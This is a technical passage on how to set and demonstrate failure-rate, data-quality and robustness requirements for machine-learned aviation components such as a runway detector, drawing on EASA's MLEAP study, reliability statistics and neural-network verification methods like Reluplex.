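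When the monitor catches an error, the pilot loses the guidance, which could happen on up to 99 approaches in 100,000. If losing the guidance is a minor failure, as it is for the alignment aid, the usual limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The caught errors alone would use almost all of that limit, leaving very little of it for false alarms.

### From frames to approaches

Developers often measure a detector frame by frame, but the limit in the example applies to whole approaches. Let the camera deliver *n* frames per approach and let *q* be the share of frames with a wrong position. If one wrong frame is enough to mislead the pilot and errors are independent, the rate per approach is

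P = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If errors last for the whole approach, so that either every frame is wrong or none is, the error rate per approach equals the per-frame rate *q*. With 1,000 frames, meeting the limit of 10⁻³ per approach requires a per-frame error rate of about 10⁻⁶ if errors are independent and 10⁻³ if they persist.

Many designs do not react to a single frame. Suppose the display processes frames in blocks of ten and shows a wrong position only if at least six frames in a block are wrong. The table gives the share of misleading approaches when 1 per cent of frames are wrong.

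| How errors occur | One wrong frame misleads | Six wrong frames in a block mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.99996 | 0.00000002 |
| In whole blocks of ten frames | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| For the whole approach | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Only one of the six results meets the limit of 0.001, and it assumes independent errors. That assumption is not justified for real camera frames, because when sunlight on a wet runway misleads the detector, the camera sees almost the same scene a tenth of a second later.

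Voting over several frames removes brief errors but does little against lasting ones. Treating errors in different frames as independent overstates the risk if a single wrong frame can mislead, and understates it if the design relies on voting. The developer should state the requirement per landing approach and test it on complete approaches, counting a million frames from ten landings as only ten samples.

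### Deriving a requirement from the safety target

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, derives a per-image requirement from a system safety target. Its example is a camera system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about "No Entry" signs. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a failure of the alert is classed as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to work out that the sign-detection component may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

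The time available for detection is short. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs about 20 more to stop. The component must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves little more than a second. The design uses 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six of them show it, so seven misses are enough to lose the sign. If each image has the same independent probability *p* of a miss, the requirement is

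P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The largest acceptable *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave some margin, which lowers the calculated rate of missed signs to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. On this calculation, a network that misses one image in ten meets the requirement for a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

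Pai acknowledges that consecutive video images are not independent. It argues that the formula only sets requirements, which developers must verify with realistic, correlated images. But the per-image requirement guarantees the safety target only if the errors are independent. Suppose the network misses every image of one sign in ten, perhaps because those signs have faded. It meets the limit of 0.1 per image but misses 10 per cent of signs, which is 500 times the target.

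This network would fail Pai's separate requirement on missed signs per taxi operation, provided that the tests include enough different signs. The per-image figure is useful for screening models early, but acceptance of the component should depend on the result per operation. The derivation also leaves out false alarms and signs that resemble "No Entry" signs, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

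Dalla Corte instead sets the model's limit by judgement, using the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a safety threshold. For a major failure, the limit is 5 per cent overall, minus a margin for worse performance on new data, and 7.5 per cent in the weakest parts of the domain. Dalla Corte considers these values ambitious but achievable and relies on monitors, backups and the crew for the remaining protection. The method does not connect the 5 per cent limit to the hardware limit of 10⁻⁵.

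The threshold matters as much as the percentage. For the alignment aid it is about 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres), which Dalla Corte derives from a navigation standard for approaches. The helicopter covers only about 620 to 820 metres in the ten seconds that the model predicts, so an error of about half that distance would still count as acceptable. A low exceedance rate would therefore be weak evidence that the guidance is useful for finding the centreline.

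The thesis also suggests formulas to convert the exceedance rate into failures per flight hour. At five outputs a second and a 5 per cent exceedance rate, at least one exceedance an hour is practically certain. If a failure requires seven exceedances in a row, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, which is below 10⁻⁵. Dalla Corte keeps these formulas out of the main method because they assume independent events.

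EASA's guidance allows for either approach. It calls for developers to use metrics that conservatively estimate how often each type of failure will occur, and to add a margin for new data. They then examine how later processing changes the failure rate and where in the domain the errors concentrate. If the margin is too large to be practical, they can constrain the learning process further or change the system design.

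### Whether learned behaviour can have a failure rate

All these calculations assign a probability of failure to a trained model's behaviour. Conventional practice assigns none to software, and the recommended method for fault trees includes only hardware failures. A frozen network is like ordinary software in that it always gives the same answer to the same image. So on the conventional view, its errors are design errors, which developers should deal with through the assurance level.

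Pai replies that the randomness comes from the inputs. The model *f* is fixed, but nobody can predict exactly which images the camera will deliver. If each input *x* occurs with probability P(*x*), the model's probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(*x*), summed over every *x* for which *f*(*x*) is wrong

For a classifier with two possible answers, Pai proves that this equals the generalisation error, which is the average error on new inputs. Machine learning developers already try to estimate this error.

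The proof shows that a failure rate can exist, but the same formula would apply to a hand-written program with a bug. The stronger reason for treating learned components differently is practical. Programmers correct the bugs they find, and the safety assessment assumes that the development process has dealt with the rest. Developers of a learned model usually release it knowing that it will get some inputs wrong, and they have test results that indicate how many. A safety assessment that left out that number would ignore known errors.

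The most serious difficulty is P(*x*), because a developer rarely knows how often each combination of runway, light and weather will occur, and the frequencies can change. If an airline begins flying to snowy airports, a model's failure rate may rise even though the model has not changed. Pai accepts that the rate is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable. The definition of the operational domain should therefore include how often conditions occur as well as their ranges.

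Regulators have not settled how to set safety targets for machine learning components. EASA asks for failure probabilities where the safety assessment is quantitative, but in a footnote in Issue 2 it describes relating them to safety analysis as "challenging" and in need of further investigation. Agogino and colleagues also observe that model metrics are hard to relate to safety objectives. Dalla Corte doubts that limits written for hardware are right for AI and suggests that AI may need new ones. Parts of Pai's work have informed the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee.

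None of these proposals would replace the assurance level with a failure rate. Pai assigns the component both because they address different problems. The rate accounts for the errors that developers expect to remain in the trained model. The assurance level determines how thoroughly developers must look for mistakes they do not know about, such as wrong labels or a faulty conversion to the aircraft's computer.

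## Showing that the data are adequate and the model is accurate

The runway detector in the earlier example is allowed to give misleading output on at most one approach in 1,000 if an independent monitor catches 99 per cent of its errors, and on at most one in 100,000 without a monitor. To show that the detector meets either limit, the developer runs the frozen model on test approaches and counts the failures. The count is weak evidence unless the test approaches resemble those the aircraft will fly, are correctly labelled and were not used to build the model.

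### How faulty data distort a test score

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training process. It happens easily with video. Suppose a developer films ten landings and assigns each of the 10,000 frames at random to training or test. Almost every test frame then has a nearly identical frame in the training set, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. The model can score similarly well on both sets by memorizing the ten landings, then score much worse on the first new flight.

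EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* (2024) lists less obvious causes of leakage between training and test data. A developer might duplicate examples of rare classes, generate altered copies of images or select input features before splitting the data, but all three steps should come after the split. The safest split keeps all the data from each flight in the same set. If the detector must work at runways it has never seen, all the data from each runway should also stay in the same set.

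Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, recommend that a separate quality or certification team hold the test set and that developers never see it. They also want every image and label under version control, with a digital fingerprint to reveal changes. Fingerprints match only exact copies, so finding brightened or resized copies requires a search for similar images. Downloaded pretrained models are a further risk because their original training data may include pictures of the test runways.

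Duplicated scenes within the test set can also make the score less certain than the number of images suggests, though it may still be right on average. If half the frames came from one overcast morning, the score largely reflects how the model performs on images from that morning. A developer can detect this by leaving out one flight at a time and checking whether the score changes.

The test score does not show which parts of the operational domain are missing from the data, because the test contains no images from those parts on which the model could fail. The developer has to find the gaps by checking the descriptions of the images. Ten domain parameters, such as distance, sun angle and rainfall, each divided into five ranges, give about 9.8 million combinations. No test programme will cover them all, but there are only 1,125 combinations of two ranges from different parameters, and a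 developer can check that the data include each one that can occur.

Errors in the test labels distort the measured error rate. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model appears to fail 1 per cent of the time. Developers naturally recheck the cases where the model and the label disagree. If they recheck only those, they correct labels that made the model look worse but miss the cases where the model and the label are both wrong, such as a taxiway that both the labeller and the model took for a runway. The measured error rate is then too low. A second labeller should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree.

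### Complete or representative

A dataset is complete if it covers the whole operational domain, and representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they do in service. The two aims conflict. If heavy rain occurs on 1 per cent of approaches, a representative set of 3,000 approaches contains about 30 in heavy rain, which is too few for training or testing.

Durand and colleagues resolve the conflict for test data by deliberately including rare cases and weighting each result by how likely the case is in operation. The weights have to come from sources outside the dataset, such as airport weather records and flight logs.

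Developers can also train a second model to distinguish test images from images recorded in service. If it does better than chance, the two sets differ. The difference may be harmless, such as a speck on one lens, so someone has to find out what it is. A result no better than chance is less conclusive, since another model might have found a difference.

Durand and colleagues suggest using S², an indicator from FAA research, to assess whether the training data cover the model's operating range. At the time, researchers had worked it out only for a single neuron without an activation function, which is far simpler than a network that processes camera images.

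### What the MLEAP study tested

EASA commissioned the two-year Machine Learning Application Approval project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to meet the hardest objectives in its concept paper. The Airbus subsidiary Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report, the first findings went into Issue 2 of the concept paper, and the rest were to support the agency's rulemaking and its work in the EUROCAE group. The conclusions are the consortium's and do not bind EASA.

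Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), the study's executive summary, describe three aviation applications:

- speech recognition for air traffic control, with a target of at most 10 per cent wrong words;
- detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy;
- ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which a network has to reproduce large lookup tables.

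The consortium reviewed more than 80 references on data quality and identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. It tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger ones its staff knew well, and finally on the three applications. The methods included measures of how evenly the data are spread and how many of a network's nodes the data activate.

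No single method was enough. Most measured data quality in general, and none could isolate even one group of the factors. The methods gave useful information on tables and images but not on speech. They fall short because nobody can measure how well a dataset represents reality without knowing how often each condition occurs. Galibert and colleagues therefore recommend combining several methods, some applied before training and others that use the trained model to find weak spots.

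EASA's report suggests, as a first requirement, that developers document which factors they considered, which methods they used and why. Experts would then judge whether this was enough. This is a modest result for a project that was looking for means of compliance, since an authority will still rely on expert judgement to decide whether an image dataset is adequate.

The speech recognition experiment shows that a narrow dataset can hide a model's weaknesses. Airbus had trained its model on about five hours of recordings from French airports. The consortium tested it on held-out recordings from the same collection and on ATCO2, a public collection with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents. It also tested two open-source models trained on other collections.

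| Model | Wrong words, Airbus recordings | Wrong words, ATCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus model | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| Open-source model 1 | 43.70% | 45.54% |
| Open-source model 2 | 34.63% | 36.27% |

The Airbus model came close to the 10 per cent target on its own test set, far ahead of the other models, but it was almost useless on ATCO2. The report attributes this partly to the model's design and partly to the recording equipment, which was probably the same at all the French airports and differed from ATCO2's in ways people often cannot hear. Accents probably contributed too. The open-source models' performance changed less between the two collections, but this is less impressive than it looks because both collections were new to them. Still, a developer with only the Airbus recordings would have had no warning of the poor results on ATCO2, however carefully it had separated training data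 from test data.

### How many approaches a test needs

Suppose that the data are sound and that each approach is an independent trial in which the detector misleads with probability *p*. The chance that *n* approaches pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a detector with a failure rate of *p* or worse must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

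The table gives the result for four failure rates. It also shows how long the test would take for one test aircraft flying ten approaches a day, and for 100 airliners that each record five approaches a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Approaches without a failure | One test aircraft | 100 airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10 months | 6 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | About 299,600 | 82 years | 20 months |
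| 10⁻⁷ | About 30 million | 8,200 years | 164 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 3 billion | 820,000 years | 16,400 years |

One aircraft can complete the runway detector's required test in a year if the detector has a monitor; otherwise, the test requires recordings from a whole fleet. Testing cannot demonstrate the rates required for hazardous and catastrophic failures, with or without a monitor.

The monitor saves less testing than this suggests, because the developer also has to prove that the monitor works. To show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of the detector's errors, the developer must test it on 299 errors and find that it catches them all. A detector that errs once in a thousand approaches takes about 299,000 approaches to produce that many. The saving is real only if the developer can produce the errors deliberately and show that they resemble the natural ones.

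A test that allows no failures can also reject good components. A detector with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 approaches. The developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some failures. At the same confidence, allowing one failure raises the number of approaches to about 4,740, allowing two raises it to about 6,290, and allowing three raises it to about 7,750. The same detector has a 99 per cent chance of passing the longest of these tests.

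The developer has to choose the plan before the test begins. If it plans 2,995 approaches but extends the test to 4,742 after a single failure, hoping to see no more, a detector with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻³ has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

Retraining the model after a failure is a bigger problem because it produces a different model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad correction to a conventional program can make it worse by any amount, and that only a long period without failures can show that it did not. A programmer can at least limit the correction to a few lines, but retraining can change every weight in the network, so earlier successes are weak evidence about the new version.

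### Frames, flights and reused test sets

Three approaches at 1,000 frames each count as only three trials, and passing all three rules out only failure rates above 63 per cent. If the developer does need a rate per frame, a standard correction gives the number of independent frames that one approach is worth:

effective frames = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of frames and *r* is the correlation between failures on two frames of the same approach. With 1,000 frames and a correlation of only 0.1, an approach provides about as much information as ten independent frames.

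Separate approaches can also be related. A fleet of 100 airliners could record 2,995 approaches in six days, but all would be flown in one week's weather, and many to the same few runways. The calculation is valid only if the approaches are a random sample of those the component will be used on. Spreading the recording over a year and many airports therefore matters as much as reaching 2,995.

A developer can test a new version of the detector on old recordings because the detector doesn't steer the aircraft. This is an advantage over flight tests of conventional systems, but each reuse weakens the evidence. If a developer tries twenty candidate models on the same test and keeps one that passes, the chance that a bad model passes can be up to twenty times higher. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, each bad candidate's chance of passing must be limited to 0.25 per cent, which doubles the length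 of the test to 5,989 approaches. This correction assumes that nobody used one candidate's results to design the next.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality asks for more

Machine learning papers often use a different formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality. EASA's MLEAP report gives it under the name of a Chernoff bound. With probability 1 − δ, the true error rate differs from the rate on the test set by at most ε if the number of independent test examples is at least

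*N* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The report considers a margin of 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence, which requires 265 million examples. Under the formula, the number of examples grows quadratically as the margin shrinks, not exponentially as the report says, so a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times more data.

For the runway detector, only the upper limit matters, so the 2 inside the logarithm drops out. Ruling out a failure rate above 10⁻³ with 95 per cent confidence then takes about 1.5 million approaches without a failure, 500 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

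Both results are correct. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, including 50 per cent, where results vary most from one sample to the next. Results vary far less when failures are rare, and the exact calculation accounts for this. Hoeffding's inequality is convenient for ordinary accuracy figures. For example, on a test set of 10,000 images it puts the true accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95 per cent confidence. For rare failures it requires more data than the exact calculation, so if an authority insisted on it, a test that was achievable with the exact calculation would become impossible.

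### Bounds that depend on the model's complexity

EASA's objective LM-04 asks for a quantifiable guarantee of performance on new inputs, and LM-14 asks applicants to confirm it on the test data. The MLEAP consortium examined 13 theorems that could supply such a guarantee. Most work like the one that Delseny and colleagues considered, adding to the training error a penalty that depends on the number of examples and usually on the model's complexity. In McAllester's bound, one of those tested, the penalty is

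√[(KL + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln *N* + 8) / (2*N* − 1)]

*N* is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. KL measures how far training moved the model from a starting assumption about its weights. The developer must choose this assumption before seeing the data. A large network has more weights to move, so its KL term tends to be larger. Other theorems use the number and size of the layers, or how much the model would change if one training example were different.

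These bounds are attractive because some of them provide a guarantee before training and without a test set. But they are loose because many of them must hold for every function that the network could represent, including functions that merely memorise the training data, even though training rarely produces these.

The consortium tested the bounds on Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It built six networks and measured their cross-entropy loss, which is zero for a confident correct answer and about 2.3 for a model that gives every class the same probability. A bound on the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data had to be below about 1 to be informative. The measured gap was at most 0.4. The table shows McAllester's bound at 95 per cent confidence.

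| Network | Adjustable parameters | Bound before training | Bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 1,502,650 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Convolutional 2 | 1,226,090 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Convolutional 3 | 8,312,914 | 17 | 2.9 |
| Fully connected 1 | 567,434 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Fully connected 2 | 22,474,890 | 28 | 4.9 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3,644,634 | 11 | 2.4 |

None of the values was below 1, although McAllester's bound was among the tightest. Another bound reached 62,218 for the largest network. The bounds were also a poor guide to choosing a design. Before training, they favoured the smallest fully connected network over the third, which came out ahead in the consortium's comparison on validation data.

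The consortium then built a smaller convolutional network with 424,810 parameters. One bound, Cantoni's, fell from 14.4 to 0.8 after training, but accuracy also fell, from 91 to 89 per cent. The actual gap between training and test loss was 0.05, so even this bound was 16 times too large. A developer who chose models by their bounds would lose accuracy and still have only a weak guarantee.

Adding artificial training data did not reliably help either. The consortium enlarged the training set with copies of the images, rotated by up to 10° and shifted slightly. The loss on the unaltered test images fell until the training set reached 100,000 images, 40,000 of them altered, and then rose. The consortium attributes the rise to the training set no longer representing the test set.

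In the aviation applications, Galibert and colleagues report precise bounds for moderately sized networks and inconclusive ones for deep networks. For the speech models, the bounds calculated before training were uninformative.

A developer can therefore satisfy the wording of these objectives without learning anything useful. EASA's report acknowledges that a very loose bound will pass the check in LM-14 but gives no confidence that the model performs similarly on training and test data. A bound calculated from an untouched test set is more useful for a large network, because it does not depend on the network's complexity. On the 10,000 test images of Fashion-MNIST, it limits the uncertainty in accuracy to 1.4 percentage points. The developer cannot know the result before training but can use the same formulas to plan the size of the test set. The consortium also recommends hypothesis tests,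 simulation, an analysis of where the errors occur, and conformal prediction, which attaches a set of likely answers to each output.

### The older argument about very low failure rates

The limits of testing were known long before neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli in the same year by asking what a rational observer should believe after a long test without failures.

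An observer who starts with no opinion about the software, and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without a failure, should assign this probability to its surviving a further time *t*:

P(no failure for a further *t*) = *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance of another 1,000. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before there was an even chance of a billion more.

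Finding and correcting faults does not avoid the problem. In one test record that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

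Even so, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is not unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that for one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it means a probability of about 0.1 of a single such failure in 30 years. They object that nobody can demonstrate that a system meets it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Authorities have approved software that needs this reliability on other grounds. The head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, quoted in *Design for Validation*, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

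The argument applies fully to learned components at levels A and B, but it does not rule out testing as the main evidence for a detector that is allowed to fail once in a thousand approaches.

### Whether earlier experience can replace tests

An observer who already has good reason to trust the software needs less testing. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior confidence counts as *b* hours without failure, and the observer can expect an even chance that the software will run for another *b* + *t*₀ hours without failing. If the goal is a million hours and the developer can test for a thousand, the prior evidence has to be equivalent to 999,000 hours, so the test adds almost nothing to what the observer already believed.

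Evidence of that strength is hard to find. One candidate is the record of the development process. If a method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, an observer without other information should put the probability that the next one succeeds at

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes, this leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next product will fall short. The calculation also assumes that the products are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software. Learned components are at a further disadvantage because few have a long service record, and two networks with the same design but different training data can behave very differently. Combining a good process record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but the gain is too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

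### Testing rare conditions on purpose

If heavy rain occurs on 1 per cent of flights, a representative test of 2,995 approaches would include about 30 in heavy rain. Even if all 30 succeed, the failure rate in heavy rain could be as high as 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The average failure rate would meet the target, but an airline that flies mainly to rainy airports could not rely on it.

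Stratified testing divides the domain into conditions and tests each separately. The overall failure rate is then

*p* = Σ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ

where *w*ₛ is the share of flights in condition *s* and *p*ₛ is the failure rate there. The developer might allow a rate of 2 per cent in heavy rain, which uses up a fifth of the overall limit of 10⁻³, and about 0.08 per cent elsewhere. With no failures, 183 rainy approaches and 4,564 others are enough to show both at once with 95 per cent confidence. This is more testing than the 2,995 approaches of the simple plan. In return, the developer knows the limit for each condition and can recalculate the overall rate if rain becomes more common.

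The saving is much larger when failures are concentrated in a known rare condition. Suppose the detector fails only in a kind of glare that affects one approach in 10,000, and fails in one in ten of those approaches. Its overall failure rate is then 10⁻⁵, so an ordinary test would need 100,000 approaches, on average, to produce one failure. A test of 1,000 approaches in glare would produce about 100 failures. Multiplying the observed 10 per cent failure rate by the frequency of glare gives the overall rate.

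Importance sampling extends this idea to a continuous range of conditions. It draws more tests from the conditions where failures are likely, then gives those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. Durand and colleagues build on a method that also fits a quick-to-compute approximation of the detector's behaviour to a small number of well-chosen tests. They apply it to camera-based landing.

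These methods assume that the developer knows how often each condition occurs and has found all the conditions in which the detector fails, but the tests establish neither. If glare is ten times more common than the developer thinks, so are the failures it causes. The estimate of 10⁻⁵ also assumes no failures outside glare, and proving that to the same precision requires about 300,000 ordinary approaches.

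### What a simulator has to prove

Few developers can wait to collect real images from a thousand landing approaches in rare glare, so they generate synthetic ones. A simulator can produce any condition, and its labels are exact because the runway's position is set in the simulation. Durand and colleagues propose applying the same controls to synthetic data as to real data and requiring flight tests to validate any simulator.

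The detector should succeed and fail on simulated approaches as it does on the corresponding real ones. Developers can test this by recreating recorded approaches in the simulator and comparing the results pair by pair. Realistic-looking images are not enough, because the speech experiment showed that a model can react strongly to differences that people do not perceive.

Let *d* be the probability that the detector passes the simulated version of an approach but fails the real one. Then

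real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *d*

A billion simulated approaches can make the first term on the right very small, but only real approaches can limit the second. To show that *d* is below 10⁻⁵ from paired comparisons alone, the developer needs about 299,600 real approaches without a disagreement, which would have been enough to test the detector directly. To claim more from fewer flights, the developer needs another argument for the simulator's accuracy, such as a validated physical model of the camera and the light.

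The requirement is much easier to meet in a rare condition. Glare affects one approach in 10,000, so even if the simulator misses a failure in 10 per cent of those cases, the missed failures add only 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate. Twenty-nine real approaches in glare without a disagreement are enough to support the 10 per cent limit. The most economical plan is therefore to use real recordings for common conditions and simulation for rare ones, with a few dozen real flights in each rare condition to check the simulator. Conditions that nobody has thought to simulate can appear only in the real recordings.

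## Showing that the model is robust

An accuracy test measures how often the runway detector is right on the images in its test set, but not what it would do if one of those images were a little noisier, darker or more blurred. To show robustness, the developer takes an input with a known answer, defines a range of changes to it, and shows that the output stays acceptable across the whole range.

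### Turning a disturbance into a testable property

The range of disturbances the model must tolerate should come from the equipment and the operating conditions. Suppose the camera exposes each frame for 10 milliseconds, the aircraft can pitch at 4° a second, and one degree of view covers 50 pixels. The picture can then smear over two pixels, so the detector has to tolerate at least that much blur.

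| Disturbance | Where the range comes from | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Measurements of the camera | Each pixel separately |
| Blur | Exposure time, vibration and rotation | Length and direction of the smear |
| Brightness | Light levels in the operational design domain | One value for the whole image |
| Fog or rain | Visibility and rainfall limits in the domain | Density, and distance to each object |
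| Deliberate attack | What an attacker could reach, such as the runway surface or the lens | Anything the attacker controls |

Let *T*(*x*, *p*) be the image *x* after a disturbance of strength *p*, and let *u* be the correct answer. The property is then

|*f*(*T*(*x*, *p*)) − *u*| ≤ tolerance, for every *p* in the permitted range

The usual definition of local robustness compares the model's output on a disturbed image with its output on the undisturbed image, so a model can pass by repeating the same wrong answer. A developer who uses this definition has to split the error tolerance between the model's error on undisturbed images and the change caused by the disturbance. If the position is allowed to be wrong by 10 metres and the model is already wrong by up to 6 metres on undisturbed images, the disturbance may add only 4 metres.

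The same approach works for components that read measurements. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lets each input vary by 5 per cent and sets upper and lower limits for each output. The property holds if the largest possible overshoot of any limit is zero or less, so verification becomes a search for that maximum. Collins Aerospace wrote similar properties for networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part. In some, 2 to 16 inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to move only in the expected direction when an input shifts.

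Random tests suit natural causes of failure such as noise, blur and weather, because a developer can accept failures that are rare enough. An attacker searches for failures and needs only one, so robustness to attacks calls for evidence about the worst case.

### Perturbation tests and searches for failures

The method that needs the least computation is to add the disturbance to recorded images at increasing strength and count the errors. It works for networks of any size and requires one run of the network per test. If 2,995 random disturbances of an image cause no error, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand such disturbances would cause one. That holds only for disturbances drawn in the same way, so the artificial noise has to resemble the camera's.

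Random tests reveal very little about the worst case. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs, the weights all have size *w*, and every input changes by ε. The score moves by *nw*ε if all the changes push it the same way. If their directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about √*n* × *w*ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the worst change moves this score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

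Developers therefore also search for failures. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which calculates which small change to each input would worsen the output most, takes a step in that direction, and moves the result back into the permitted range if necessary. It repeats this from many starting points. Anyone can confirm a failure it finds by running the network, but the search can miss failures.

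*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which provide evidence of how well such searches work. One tool, SuperSimple, runs a gradient search and then one fairly simple kind of proof. On 1,080 properties of networks that classify sentences, it found all 662 violations that the best tools found. On a benchmark whose designers had hidden failures from gradient searches, it found no violations, while the winning tool found 45. Ordinary training is unlikely to hide failures so well, but a developer cannot rule this out from the search alone.

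The statistical test that Levy and Perl want regulators to use relies on RoMA, an existing method that estimates how likely a random disturbance is to cause an error. RoMA disturbs an input many times and each time records the highest score among the wrong answers. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses it to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA came within 1 per cent of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

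The fitted distribution is the weak point, because a few thousand samples contain almost no information about an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵. An estimate that small depends on the assumption that the scores stay normally distributed far beyond the observed range, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this does not hold everywhere. An extension of RoMA to a whole category of inputs averages the results for a random sample and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, that margin is almost 4 percentage points, which is far too wide to show that the runway detector meets its limit of one in a thousand.

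### A proof by hand

A proof covers every input in the range, including those nobody tested. This network has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

The sensors read *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, and each reading may be off by up to 0.1. The developer wants to prove that *y* stays above 0 for every *x*₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and *x*₂ in [0.4, 0.6].

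The simplest method works out a range for each node in turn:

- *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so *h*₁ is in [0.3, 0.7].
- *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 is at least 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7, so *h*₂ is also in [0.3, 0.7].
- *y* is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1 and at most 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1.

The lower limit is negative, so this calculation does not prove the property. But no permitted input gives −0.1, because *h*₁ is 0.3 only when *x*₁ is 0.9, and *h*₂ is 0.7 only when *x*₁ is 1.1. The calculation treats the two nodes as independent although they share their inputs.

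An exact calculation keeps track of the connection. Both sums are positive throughout the range, so both ReLUs pass them on unchanged, and

*y* = 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1

This is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.9 and *x*₂ = 0.6, where *y* = 0.1. The property is true.

If each sensor may be wrong by up to ε instead of 0.1, the true minimum is 0.5 − 4ε, while the interval method gives 0.5 − 6ε. The network is therefore robust to any error below 0.125, but the interval method can prove this only for errors below about 0.083.

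### Exact verification with Reluplex

The exact calculation was easy because both nodes were active throughout. If a node's sum can be either positive or negative, there are two cases to check, and *n* such nodes can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive nodes. It searches for an input that violates the property by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It treats a node's sum and its output as separate variables, which may be inconsistent at first. The program corrects these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a node into its active and inactive cases only after correcting that node five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other nodes, and after splitting about 10 per cent of the nodes, the program could often resolve the rest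 without splitting them. If it exhausts the cases without finding a violation, the property holds.

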